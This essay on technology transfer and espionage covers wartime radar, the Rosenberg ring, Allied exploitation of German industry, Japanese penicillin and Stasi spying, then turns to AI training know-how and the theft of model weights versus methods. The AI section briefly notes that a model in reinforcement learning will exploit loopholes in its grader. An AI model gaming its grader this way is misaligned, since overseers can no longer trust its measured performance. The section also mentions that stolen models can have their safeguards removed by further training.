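The usual figures for the effect on Raytheon's output are 17 magnetrons a day in 1941 and 2,600 a day later. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Percy L. Spencer* gives both, while the museum catalogue puts the later rate at 2,400. At either rate, Raytheon made more in a day than the two British firms had made in total by the end of 1941. The starting figure is less certain, because Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site, gives one magnetron a week. Both may be right for different months of 1941, when Raytheon was only beginning production.

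The increase cannot all be due to the new method. The New England Historical Society's *Percy Spencer Melts a Chocolate Bar, Invents the Microwave Oven* reports that Spencer's staff grew from 15 to 5,000 during the war. By those figures, output per person fell from a little over one magnetron a day to about half of one. The comparison is unfair to Spencer, since many of the 5,000 probably made other things and later magnetrons were more complicated. But it suggests that stamping helped mainly by letting Raytheon employ thousands of people who were not skilled machinists.

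The same article credits Raytheon with 80 percent of the magnetrons in American and British radar. That is probably too high, since at least six American companies and Northern Electric together made well over a million. Western Electric's 725A, which worked at the shorter wavelength of 3 centimetres, accounted for more than 250,000 of them.

British firms in turn received the design details of the 725A and developed their own versions, which went into production at the end of 1943. By then about 90,000 American 725As were on their way to London. According to the museum catalogue, some also went to the Soviet Union under Lend-Lease.

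### The Rotterdam set

Germany got the magnetron because Britain used it in H2S, a bomber radar. H2S showed crews the ground beneath them at night or through cloud, since water, open land and towns send back different echoes. It was useful only over enemy-held territory, where some bombers were bound to crash. The British fitted an explosive charge to destroy the set, hoping to keep it secret even while using it. On the night of 2 February 1943 a bomber on a raid against Cologne came down near Rotterdam, and the charge failed to go off.

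The discovery astonished the Germans, according to Redhead. Their radar was highly developed, but they had no powerful source of microwaves. Yet an American magazine had reported in 1935 that the Berlin firm Telefunken was already experimenting with 10-centimetre microwaves from an older kind of magnetron to find aircraft through fog and cloud.

Telefunken now had orders to examine the wreck and build six replicas. German engineers copied the magnetron very quickly, including its British type number. The captured tube was strapped, so they got Sayers's improvement too.

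The first German equipment to use the discovery in service was Naxos, a receiver that picked up 10-centimetre signals and did not need a magnetron. Germany introduced it in September 1943, seven months after the crash. Night fighters used one version to home in on bombers carrying H2S, and submarines used another to warn them of aircraft hunting them by radar. Germany's previous warning receiver could not detect such short waves. For the first year at least, the wavelength was probably the most useful secret in the wreck.

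Radars with copied magnetrons took much longer. In 1944 the Germans put a few ground-mapping sets called Berlin into patrol aircraft. A Berlin set for night fighters arrived in April 1945, a month before the surrender, and only about 25 saw service. The Germans also captured an American 3-centimetre radar in 1944 and had its magnetron in production by early 1945, but they made only a few tens of their 12-cavity type, according to the museum catalogue.

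Several things probably caused the delay. A magnetron only transmits, and a radar also needs a sensitive receiver, a special aerial and a display. German firms had little experience of making these for 10-centimetre waves. They could see from the wreck how the British had done it, but they still had to make every part while Allied bombers attacked their factories. Telefunken also had to keep supplying the longer-wave Lichtenstein radars on which German night fighters already depended.

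The Germans were not especially slow, however. Britain took 13 months to go from Randall and Boot's first tube to sea trials of a naval radar in March 1941. A new team took another year, from January 1942, to bring H2S into use. Germany had its first few airborne sets within two years of the crash. The capture spared it the work of inventing the tube, but that had taken Randall and Boot only a few months. Germany started three years behind and could not catch up in two years of work under bombing.

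### Engineers who could read everything

The Soviet Union got some of its information on American radar from people who worked on it. Julius Rosenberg, who is remembered for atomic spying, was an engineer employed by the US Army and ran a group of spies who were mostly engineers too. According to a message from the historian Ronald Radosh, reported in The New York Sun's *A Grand Jury Unlocked*, the group's electronics secrets were more valuable than its atomic material, which only confirmed what Moscow had learned from better-placed scientists.

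The journalist Steven Usdin reconstructs this side of the case from FBI files, decoded Soviet cables and interviews. Two of Rosenberg's friends, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, worked at Western Electric, a major maker of military radar. Usdin (2005), in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates*, stresses that they were junior. Barr and Sarant helped design manufacturing processes, and Rosenberg inspected finished equipment for quality.

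Those jobs gave them better access than many senior scientists had, and exposed them to how a radar was manufactured as well as how it worked. The army compartmentalized research, for example by having different institutions design different parts of a weapon. But the engineers who put the parts together and worked out how to make them in quantity needed to understand the whole weapon and every component. Western Electric also encouraged its production engineers to study other projects, because experience with one often helped with another. A former supervisor told the FBI that Barr's department had "complete freedom of the plant".

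Barr and Sarant photographed documents in a Greenwich Village apartment. Alexander Feklisov, one of their Soviet handlers, later wrote that they supplied more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programmes. He put the whole group's total at more than 20,000 pages, plus a 12,000-page design manual for the first American jet fighter. Feklisov had reason to make his agents look productive, but an intercepted Soviet cable of December 1944 confirms at least part of his account, reporting that Sarant had handed over 17 drawings of an airborne radar. History News Network's *Fascinating electronic archive of primary source documents about the Rosenberg case* goes further than Usdin, saying that the group passed details of virtually every American wartime radar.

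Three of the items worked together. The SCR-584 was a microwave radar from the Radiation Laboratory that tracked aircraft. The M-9 was a mechanical and electrical computer that predicted where the aircraft would be and aimed the guns. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio device in the nose of a shell that set it off close to a target. An ordinary shell had to hit the aircraft or burst at a time the gunner set in advance. When Germany began bombing Britain in 1940, officials estimated that it took 20,000 rounds to bring down one plane. Gun-laying radar and proximity fuzes together later destroyed many of the flying bombs that Germany aimed at London.

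Rosenberg delivered a physical fuze. He was the army's inspector at Emerson Radio, which made the fuzes, and The New York Review of Books describes how he set aside a defective one and replaced its parts over several months until it worked. He gave it to Feklisov as a Christmas present in 1944. An inspector could do this because his job was to know which fuzes were faulty and why.

### What the stolen radar was worth

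Usdin thinks the stolen material probably had no decisive effect on the war, because Soviet industry was struggling to make enough ordinary weapons and could not absorb advanced electronics. He thinks it was extraordinarily useful after the war. Much of it went to Admiral Axel Berg, whom Stalin had told to create a radar industry, and in 1949 Soviet factories began mass-producing replicas of the SCR-584. In a 1955 report, the CIA judged that Soviet radar production, starting from nothing in 1940, had reached or passed the American level. Soviet planners also learned from the stolen papers which approaches the Americans had tried and abandoned, and Usdin considers this almost as valuable as learning what had worked.

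The group passed the SCR-584 plans after March 1944, so the Soviet copy took up to five years to reach mass production. The Soviet Union spent some of that time ending the war and rebuilding, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the radar was to copy. The spies' contribution is also hard to separate from that of Soviet engineers. Usdin connects the stolen designs with the missile crew that shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but by then Soviet engineers had been improving the equipment for more than ten years and probably deserve a good part of the credit. The group gave the Soviet Union complete designs that American factories had already shown could be made. It can't have supplied the principle of the cavity magnetron, because the Soviet Union had published a working one before the Americans had seen one.

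Simple checks would have stopped much of this. The army fired Barr as a communist in February 1942, and Western Electric hired him within a month to work on secret airborne radar without asking the army why he had left. In March 1944 the FBI obtained Communist Party membership records naming Rosenberg, Barr and Sarant. Usdin points out that the group passed the SCR-584, the fuze and the jet fighter designs after that. The army fired Rosenberg in February 1945, and Emerson, the company from which he had taken the fuze, hired him almost at once. Officials were looking for subversives and apparently did not consider that an American engineer might be copying secret files.

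Barr and Sarant escaped arrest in 1950 and went on to lead 30 engineers at a military research institute in Prague. They set out to build an automatic anti-aircraft system, with radar feeding a computer that aimed the guns, based on designs they had worked with in America. They could not buy even basic electronic components, so the team made its own. The prototype worked, and according to Barr an improved version was still defending Czechoslovak airspace in the 1980s. In 1956 the two men moved to Leningrad, where their new laboratory's first commission came from Admiral Berg, who had received the documents they stole from Western Electric.

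## Why documents were not enough without people

The engineers Barr and Sarant gave the Soviet bloc thousands of stolen pages and later moved there themselves, so it had both the documents and people who understood them. Most governments that took a rival's technology got far more documents than experts, or far more experts than documents. Historians can compare what those governments then managed to make to judge how much documents and experts each contributed. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the governments also differed in other ways.

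During the First World War, the United States and Britain seized the patents of Germany's chemical cartels, which had dominated one of the largest industries in the world, and then promoted chemical industries of their own. Even so, the German cartels expanded abroad again between the wars. In November 1943, according to O'Reagan's dissertation, Members of Parliament in London were discussing a popular American book that described the cartels as Germany's first line of assault for the past twenty years. It is hard to say how much of this missing know-how explains, because the seized patents covered only inventions already filed, and German chemists went on inventing.

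From the fifteenth century, the earliest British patents served to attract foreign craftsmen who would teach their trade to apprentices in Britain, as O'Reagan points out in *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge*.

### The search of German industry

In 1945 Allied officials could enter almost any German factory in their zones, copy what they liked and question the staff. Many people expected a great deal from this. Sidney Kirkpatrick, the editor of an American chemical engineering magazine, wrote that May that the democracies could take "processes, patents, and know-how" instead of money or land. Units called T-Forces had advanced with the armies to secure the plants on a secret "Black List". Investigators wanted jet engines and rockets, but they also studied toys, watches, forestry, colour film and butter-making machinery.

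The Americans relied mainly on documents. O'Reagan puts the number of pages they screened at about 3 billion. They selected tens of millions, turned them into reports and sold these at home and abroad. They reportedly shipped home 55 tons of documents (Cassidy, 2019, *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of O'Reagan's later book, *Taking Nazi Technology*). They also microfilmed the files of the German patent office, which they opened to the British but not to the French or the Soviets.

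Hardly anyone could digest all this. At a page a minute, one person would need more than 150 working years to read twenty million pages. Officials sent companies weekly lists of new documents, but many reels of microfilm had no index and went unread. *Book Review*, law professor Malone's assessment of the same book, quotes a 1947 complaint by the American committee for industrial intelligence about "literally hundreds of tons of undigested data" in four countries.

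The British began in much the same way. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for industry, recruited investigators from companies, gave them uniforms and honorary military ranks, and sent them to German plants to write reports that their whole industry could use. O'Reagan argues that these reports disappointed because they left out the know-how. Investigators may also have held back the best of what they had learned, because their employers competed with the firms that would read the reports.

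British officials then turned to the Germans themselves. A panel under Sir Charles Darwin, a descendant of the naturalist, recruited scientists and technicians for British firms, and Canada, Australia, India and South Africa eagerly joined the scheme. This irritated Washington because both allies could use the same report, but a technician who moved to Britain worked for a British firm.

French civilian officials doubted early on that either papers or individual recruits would be worth much. In March 1946 the economics ministry argued that a leading scientist moved to another country was "practically rendered sterile", because he lost the colleagues and contacts that made him productive. The general who ran France's committee for scientific coordination agreed, saying that researchers worked in teams and that it was pointless to hope a few technicians taken from a laboratory could carry on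 as before. This view went further than Polanyi's example of the cyclist, who keeps his skill wherever he goes. The French officials thought some of the know-how belonged to a group and was lost when the group was broken up.

France's national research centre, the CNRS, therefore proposed placing French trainees in German laboratories to learn the work and monitor it. Officials debated how experienced the trainees should be. One feared that very young ones might pick up "more than just techniques", and another suggested sending people midway through their training. Officials also worried that the trainees would struggle to work profitably back in France, the same problem the displaced Germans were thought to have.

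The French armed forces ignored this theory. By November 1946 the armaments minister reported that he had brought in about 800 technical staff. The rocket programme alone took on at least 123 people who had worked at Peenemünde, where Germany developed the V-2 missile. British and American officials were puzzled that the French were so slow to copy documents for them. They debated for years whether the French were hiding something valuable or offering what one British official called "mediocre bait". They seldom considered that French policymakers might not think the papers worth organising.

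The Soviet Union ran some German plants where they stood and shipped others home whole, but Cassidy reports that many of the shipped buildings were never put up again because the blueprints were missing. On the night of 22 October 1946, it also removed about 3,000 German scientists, engineers and others to its own territory, and most of them had returned by 1958. The Americans and the British had been disappointed by what they learned from documents alone, but the Soviet results from equipment and people were also disappointing when the documents were missing.

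### Did the French do better?

The Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021), introducing an interview with O'Reagan, states that the French efforts "proved fruitful" while the Americans and British found their own reports relatively ineffective. This fits what Collins found among the laser builders, but the evidence for it is thin. In his dissertation, O'Reagan called the results of the trainee plan "underwhelming from a control standpoint", meaning as a way of supervising German research, and thought its main benefit probably came later, in easier cooperation between France and Germany.

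Among his reviewers, Seely (2021), in *Taking Nazi Technology*, describes the French approach as a forerunner of European collaboration, and Cassidy credits it with letting the French learn directly from the Germans. Neither names a product or process that French industry mastered this way, or compares a French factory with a British one that had worked from reports. The French advantage is plausible, but none of these writers has measured it.

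The American disappointment also has more than one explanation. Cassidy notes that much of the German technology was already known, and O'Reagan himself thinks the most important thing American investigators discovered was that their own industry led the world. Even a complete report is worthless to a reader who already uses the method it describes, so disappointment with such a report is not evidence about tacit knowledge.

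Historians disagree about the value of what the Allies took from Germany. John Gimbel, who wrote the standard history of the American effort, thought a Soviet estimate of $10 billion was probably not far off. Raymond Stokes, who studied the chemical industry, concluded that the transfers had fulfilled neither Allied hopes nor German fears. O'Reagan broadly agrees with Stokes and declines to give a figure. According to Seely, O'Reagan finds that the direct benefits were not enormous, apart from a few successes in rocketry. But in a passage Malone quotes, he concedes that anyone who wants to argue that the American gain was enormous can find plenty of evidence.

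Marvel traced much of the later American research on rubber to reports on Germany. American chemists could work from those reports because they had spent the war running their own laboratories and factories. In rocketry, where they had much less experience, the Americans brought over Wernher von Braun and a group of his colleagues.

Malone also reports O'Reagan's argument based on Germany's recovery. German inventors could not register patents between 1945 and 1949, and foreigners had copied their files, yet West Germany was an economic and scientific power again within about a decade. The recovery is good evidence that German know-how had stayed in the country, but poor evidence that others gained little, because the Germans still had whatever foreigners had copied.

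### Teaching Japan to make penicillin

Japan allows a closer comparison, because largely the same scientists tried to make penicillin twice, first in 1944 with a German review article and again from late 1946 with an American teacher. Lee (2018), in *Microbial Transformations*, uses the minutes of the Japan Penicillin Research Association, which the occupation authorities had set up in the summer of 1946, to trace the second attempt.

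The Americans had their own reasons to teach well. Local production would save their taxpayers money, and they were worried about venereal disease among their troops. They authorised the first 167 bottles in May 1946, and 50 of these went to the brothels that the Japanese government had set up for American soldiers. Japanese broth averaged only 29 units per millilitre that year, and the drug was so impure that patients jumped up in pain when doctors injected it.

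The teacher was Jackson Foster, a microbiologist from the University of Texas who had worked at Merck during the war. In November 1946 he gave three days of lectures to an audience that included 120 scientists and 201 company representatives. He handed over two litres of corn steep liquor and a mould strain, Q176, that was four to five times as powerful as the best Japanese strains. Over the next few months he also advised on building tanks for deep fermentation.

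Japanese producers improved quickly. Pure penicillin has 1,650 units per milligram, and in December 1946 the best of them were just reaching 152. Doctors reported about 300 the following September and 800 by December 1947. Japan became self-sufficient in penicillin in 1948. Lee ranks it third in the world, after the United States and Britain, but overlooks the Dutch factory at Delft.

Lee thinks that historians have given the American tanks too much credit. Most of the scientists came from the University of Tokyo's department of agricultural chemistry, where researchers had studied the moulds of sake and soy sauce long before the war. They were used to asking what a particular microbe could do, which a scientist has to know to choose among hundreds of strains. They had also spent the war making fuel alcohol and other goods out of whatever was available. To replace imported ingredients in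 the broth, they tried soybeans, burdock, rabbit bone, dried sardines, onions and brewery waste. They kept improving the old bottle method while the tanks were being built so that output would not collapse.

The scientists' background helped less with the tanks. One bacteriologist tried to deal with contamination by adding chemicals to disable the bacteria's enzymes, an idea that resembles the way brewers let harmless bacteria sour a mash to keep others out. Engineers eventually solved the problem as they had elsewhere, by sterilising the equipment and the air. Companies from other industries supplied much of the engineering. Tōyō Rayon, a textile firm, opened the first pilot tank in March 1947, and the scientists' own plant started up only in June 1948.

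Other countries also had skilled microbiologists, but some of those countries did worse at making penicillin. At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, wartime researchers wanted to wait for a deep-tank plant, but the military engineers were in a hurry and built a surface-growth plant without the researchers' support. Neither side succeeded during the war, and French firms later bought licences. In Germany the chemists were in charge, and the Berlin firm Schering bet on synthesising the drug. That failed, and German companies licensed the American method.

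Italy recruited Ernst Chain, a member of the Oxford team that developed penicillin, to its national health institute in Rome, where the director wanted a pilot plant that would serve Italian industry. The institute did important research, including the discovery of the chemical core from which firms later made new penicillins. After Chain left in 1961, the production side fared badly, and prosecutors pursued a case against the director. Recruiting Chain had given Italy an excellent laboratory but not a lasting link between it and the factories.

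Lee attributes much of Japan's success to such a link. Scientists and companies reported to the authorities twice a month, and laboratories openly shared broth recipes that a private firm would normally have guarded. The government steered companies towards penicillin by rationing raw materials, and nobody enforced foreign patents until September 1949. These unusual conditions make it hard to separate the effect of old skills from that of organisation.

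Her own evidence also shows a limit to her argument. The same people had the same skills in 1944, when they made a few grams of penicillin in bottles. After 1946 they also had a different strain, lectures, advice on tanks, and peace. Their skills probably explain why American help worked within two years, but not what Japan could have done without it. Even after the experiments with sardines, Japan had to import 125,000 gallons of corn steep liquor in 1949.

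### East Germany's stolen files

The best evidence that stolen information can bring economic benefits even when no one teaches the recipients how to use it comes from the Cold War. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of nearly all the scientific and technical material its informants in the West delivered. The database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 items. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to measure the economic value of the spying.

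The two economists sorted the items into 16 industries by means of the keywords that Stasi evaluators had attached to them. They then looked at each industry's total factor productivity, which is the *A* in the formula

output = *A* × *F*(capital, labour)

Here *F* is the output expected from an industry's machines and workers, and *A* is how far its actual output is above or below that. For each industry, the study compared the flow of stolen information with later changes in the productivity gap between East and West, allowing for the initial gap and the number of patents each side applied for.

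This correlation could be misleading if, for example, the Stasi sent more spies into industries that were about to improve anyway. So the economists repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the beginning, and then using only the changes that occurred when an informant suddenly stopped delivering. Both versions gave slightly larger effects. The economists also checked whether the stolen items predicted the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, which the theft should not have affected, and found that they did not.

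In their published article, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was a third of the Western level, for example, it would have been about 29 percent of it instead. Their working paper had a lower estimate of the overall effect, described as quantitatively modest, so the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the method and is less certain than its direction.

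Historians who have studied the Stasi's technical spying tend to call it a failure. Kristie Macrakis argues that the secrecy that spying required clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East German research suffered as money went into stealing technology. Zatlin follows one of the country's most capable spies, Gerhardt Ronneberger, in *Out of Sight* and concludes that the Stasi was much better at observing than at working out what its observations meant.

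These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the historians ask whether East Germany caught up, and the economists ask where it would have been without the spies. East Germany clearly failed to catch up in electronics, where the productivity gap was 416 percent in 1989, but the working paper estimates that the gap would have been 562 percent without the espionage.

### When stolen knowledge pays

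A recipient needs its own skills, equipment and materials to use what it gets from others, and economists call these its absorptive capacity. The East German figures give the idea some support. Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen information helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level. Yet about two thirds of the items they could assign to an industry concerned electronics and computers, where East Germany was much further behind than average. Each of these items probably did relatively little good, so the Stasi needed a great many of them to make a difference.

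The material the Stasi collected was more useful because somebody usually wanted it. East German companies sent the Stasi lists of what they needed. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics firm that also worked on microchips, applied for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. The Stasi even had a branch office at the company. American investigators in 1945 had instead collected everything and then looked for readers. An engineer stuck on a particular problem can learn a lot from one drawing, and a few very good items accounted for most of the gains in East Germany.

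The physicist Robert Oppenheimer told an interviewer in 1948 that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." O'Reagan quotes him with approval and adds the example of Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to calculate how particles interact. Cold War physicists found them nearly impossible to learn from articles and learned them from colleagues who already used them. But the person with the missing knowledge does not always have to come from the secret's owner. East Germany had reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, and engineers with that experience could supply some of what the next set of documents left out.

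A lack of materials can hold up a recipient who fully understands a method. In September 1947 the Japanese factories that made butanol, a solvent for purifying penicillin, were still idle. Foster had taught the Japanese the standard way to measure the drug's strength, which used small aluminium cups that any American laboratory could order. The Japanese had no suitable aluminium, so they cut up glass tubes instead, but could not get the ends flat.

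Theft also takes time, while the other side keeps working. The Stasi delivered information on making highly integrated circuits in May 1988, eighteen months after Biermann's request, and the technology for the 1-megabit chip arrived that September. The Stasi recorded his request as only partly fulfilled. The IBM 360, a mainframe computer of the 1960s, had been easier, and the East German firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year by 1973. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, said of the whole effort, "It's a way to keep up".

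Relying on espionage may also make it harder to keep up. Glitz and Meyersson found that industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents of their own, a sign that espionage was replacing research. Firms learn to understand other people's methods largely by doing their own research, so a country that replaces research with espionage will gradually lose the ability to use what its spies bring back.

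## What AI training know-how is and how it differs from model weights

A large training run involves hundreds of decisions, and some would be far more useful than others to a rival who stole a record of them. AI companies usually keep most of these decisions secret. In November 2026, though, the American company Reflection AI published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, about 150 pages on how the company had trained Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The report covers nearly every stage of training, so it is a convenient guide to what a developer has to know.

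### Know-how at each stage of training

Developers begin with the architecture, the layout of the formula whose weights training will adjust. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only about 23 billion of them to process each token, or word fragment. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This design was already public, and Reflection AI largely followed DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Spreading the work evenly is hard because the router can become unstable in large models, especially late in training. The usual remedy is a fixed-size correction at every training step that favours underused experts. Reflection AI instead gradually shrank the corrections to zero, and by the end the busiest expert carried only 4 percent more than an equal share.

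Then they choose the text. Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Developers commonly run standard quality filters next, but Reflection AI found that these would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the mathematical, scientific and programming web text it ended up using, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It therefore sorted the pages by subject first and worked out separate filters for each subject, using another AI model to grade thousands of sample pages from 0 to 4.

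Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose themselves, such as the learning rate. Beam's learning rate rose over the first 3,547 steps to a peak of about 0.00076 and then fell to a thousandth of that. A rival could copy the number in a second, but it suits only a model of Beam's size, trained on the same amount of text in batches of the same size. The rule behind the number is more useful:

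best peak learning rate = C × N^−α × D^−0.32 × B^0.5

Here N is the number of active weights, D the number of training tokens, and B the batch size, the amount of text that the computer processes before each adjustment. Doubling the text lowers the best rate by about a fifth. Reflection AI took the exponents for text and batch size from earlier research but had to find C and α through many trial runs on small models.

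Nobody can afford to test every idea on a full-sized model. Reflection AI used a ladder of smaller ones, with 300 million to 6 billion active weights, and tried each change on them. It first ran its standard recipe at every size and fitted a curve that predicts the error from the amount of computing. It then scored each change:

compute efficiency = computing the standard recipe would need for the same error ÷ computing actually used

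A score of 1.10 means the standard recipe would need 10 percent more computing. The company treated differences of less than 5 percent as noise. It also learned that experiments on models with fewer than half a billion active weights were of little use.

A full-sized run can still go wrong. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 6,144 chips for almost four weeks, and in a system that large some parts will fail. Towards the end, about 92 percent of the run's time went into useful training, which requires detecting faults and restarting quickly. Training can also fail because numbers inside a deep model grow too large. Each part of the model adds its result to a running total, and the total of n independent results of similar size grows roughly with √n. Beam's designers divided the total by √n at every stage. The fix is one line of algebra, but an engineer has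 to recognise the problem before applying it.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In this stage, a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, on about 10,500 chips. Much of the know-how at this stage is in writing the tasks and graders, because a model will learn to exploit a loophole in a grader. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning tasks.

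Developers also need to know how to interpret training results. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pretraining effort in which the team stopped two pilot runs, after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and adjusted the recipe before the main run. The team measured each version's current scores and how much it could still gain from later training. Scores can appear to level off while that potential is still growing, so a team that watched only the scores might stop a run too early.

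### What developers have published

Reflection AI has codified much of its know-how. Most developers write down less. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines a sample of 40 reports on open-weight models. It finds that 29 give the number of training tokens and 12 the computing used, but only 2 describe the mixture of training data well enough for others to rebuild it. Only one report gives all three. Türkoğlu had AI models read the reports, and they often disagreed about the data mixtures, so the figure of 2 is uncertain. The sample also leaves out companies that publish nothing.

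Many reports also fail to establish which innovations mattered. Together they claim 73 innovations in design or training. For 19 of these, the developers compared models that differed only in that change. For 34, they offer no comparison. Türkoğlu cites earlier researchers who tested many proposed changes to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, in one shared program and found that most did not help. A rival who copies a report faithfully can therefore waste effort on details that do nothing, as the British laboratory did when it tried to machine its laser electrodes exactly.

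Even Reflection AI withheld the program it uses to extract text from web pages, which it describes as proprietary. It says open-source alternatives often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has produced an unusually complete log of how a training method improved. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight chips. Every record comes with the model's design, training curve and training time. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) analyses these records and compares them with the history of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that inspired the contest.

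Training the largest GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672. Gundlach attributes roughly a tenfold saving to cheaper hardware, a threefold saving to better data and better use of it, and the remaining factor of a little over two to software that keeps the chips busier. He warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. One person can now repeat for less than $1,000 what a leading laboratory did five years earlier, but the published know-how covers an old, small model with 1.5 billion weights, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

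### Ideas, pipelines and judgement

RAND sorts algorithmic insights into three classes. Pretraining and training-time insights include Beam's router corrections and its separate filters for each subject. Post-training insights improve an existing model, for example through reinforcement learning. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper or better to use. Beam, for instance, comes with a helper model of 1.9 billion weights that drafts text for the large model to check. RAND suggests that post-training and inference insights may need particular attention, because a small group that could never train a large model can apply them to one it has downloaded.

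RAND also describes six characteristics of an insight. Four affect how hard it is to protect: its size, who needs access to it, the medium that holds it and how far outsiders can observe it. The other two, its transferability to other systems and its shelf life, affect how much it is worth to a thief.

These characteristics separate kinds of know-how that a company might otherwise guard in the same way. Some know-how fits in a sentence, such as the idea that a developer with a given amount of computing should train a smaller model on more text. The computing in a training run is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, so a developer who halves the model can double the text without using more computing. DeepMind researchers published this finding in 2022, after training models of many sizes on different amounts of text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the resulting efficiency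 gain at 3.7-fold. The table compares that idea, as it stood before publication, with a complete training pipeline and with a researcher's judgement about which experiments to run.

| | One-sentence idea | Training pipeline | Researcher's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few words | Tens of thousands of lines of code | Years of experience |
| Access | Everyone who plans a training run | Many engineers, each on a part | One person, though colleagues see the decisions |
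| Medium | Memory, talk, notes, code | Code, settings, documents | One person's head, and partly records of past experiments |
| Observability | Some, if outsiders learn the model's size and the amount of text | Very little | Very little |
| Transferability | Almost any language model | Best with similar chips, data and tools | Goes where the person goes |
| Shelf life | Until others find it | Parts go out of date with each new model | As long as the person keeps working in the field |

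An idea that was expensive to find can be easy to pass on if it fits in one sentence. RAND saw no strong connection between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in its workshop thought somebody could give away an idea as important as the transformer in an overheard phone call.

A pipeline's size protects it from anyone relying on memory or conversation, but much less from someone who can copy the files. The thief still has to make the code work on different chips and without the company's internal tools, and may need help from people who know why it was written that way.

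Judgement about which ideas to test is the closest thing in AI to the skill of the laser builders. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The founder of the speedrun likewise expects some of its winning tricks to fail on larger models. Someone has to guess which ideas deserve an expensive test, and a good guesser can save a company months of computing. A rival can acquire this skill by hiring that person, but can't learn much of it from a document.

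Some judgement can be codified, as Polanyi accepted for manual skills. Reflection AI's ladder replaces part of a researcher's hunch with a formula and a 5 percent threshold. A newcomer could apply these immediately but would still have to decide which changes to try on the ladder. Good records of failed experiments would help with that decision, but a thief could copy them too.

### Stealing the model or the method

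Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a RAND researcher, explained why someone would steal them. The thief avoids the cost of training, which outsiders had estimated at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding staff and infrastructure. Running a model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens at the time. The thief would need some expertise and might need to know the exact architecture, which is not always obvious from the weights, but Nevo considered these minor obstacles. The owner can no longer monitor what people do with the model, and the thief can remove its safeguards with a little more training.

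Someone who steals a model's weights gets only that model and little of the know-how behind it. But RAND notes that weights can reveal some innovations. For example, anyone who downloads Beam can count its layers and experts.

A thief could also use the stolen model to train others, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3 percent of the computing used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the computing needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't let a developer surpass that model with the same computing, so a thief who relies on it will have to keep stealing new models.

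RAND considers some insights more valuable than any single model, because a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Someone who learned the technique before it was published would have had no model to use straight away, but could have made every model they trained later more useful.

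The recipient also needs chips, data and engineers. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and outsiders often took this as the price of catching up. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Someone who stole the know-how could have skipped many of the experiments, but would still have needed many chips and people able to keep them working.

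Whether it is more dangerous to lose weights or methods therefore depends on who steals them. Nevo worried most about somebody using a stolen model to do something terrible, and then it hardly matters that the owner has a better model a few months later. A group with no engineers would gain little from a training recipe. A state with its own AI industry could already have a model nearly as good as the stolen one, and might gain more from learning how its rival will build the next one.

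### How quickly methods improve

How long a stolen method stays useful depends on how fast better ones replace it. According to a figure RAND cites, developers need about a third as much computing as the year before to train a model of a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

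The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared the dates, scale and text-prediction errors of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than greater scale. It found that the computing needed to reach a given error had halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly threefold (about 2.8) a year. The margin of error, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Ho, who worked on the study, has since conceded that it wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. He reports another researcher's argument that the true rate could be much faster, or as much as nine times slower.

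Other studies have used different evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale, and checks the result by looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less computing. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, counts only models that reached some level of ability with less computing than any before them. This favours high estimates because it follows the most efficient developer at each point. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at what people pay to run open models and deducts the effect of cheaper hardware.

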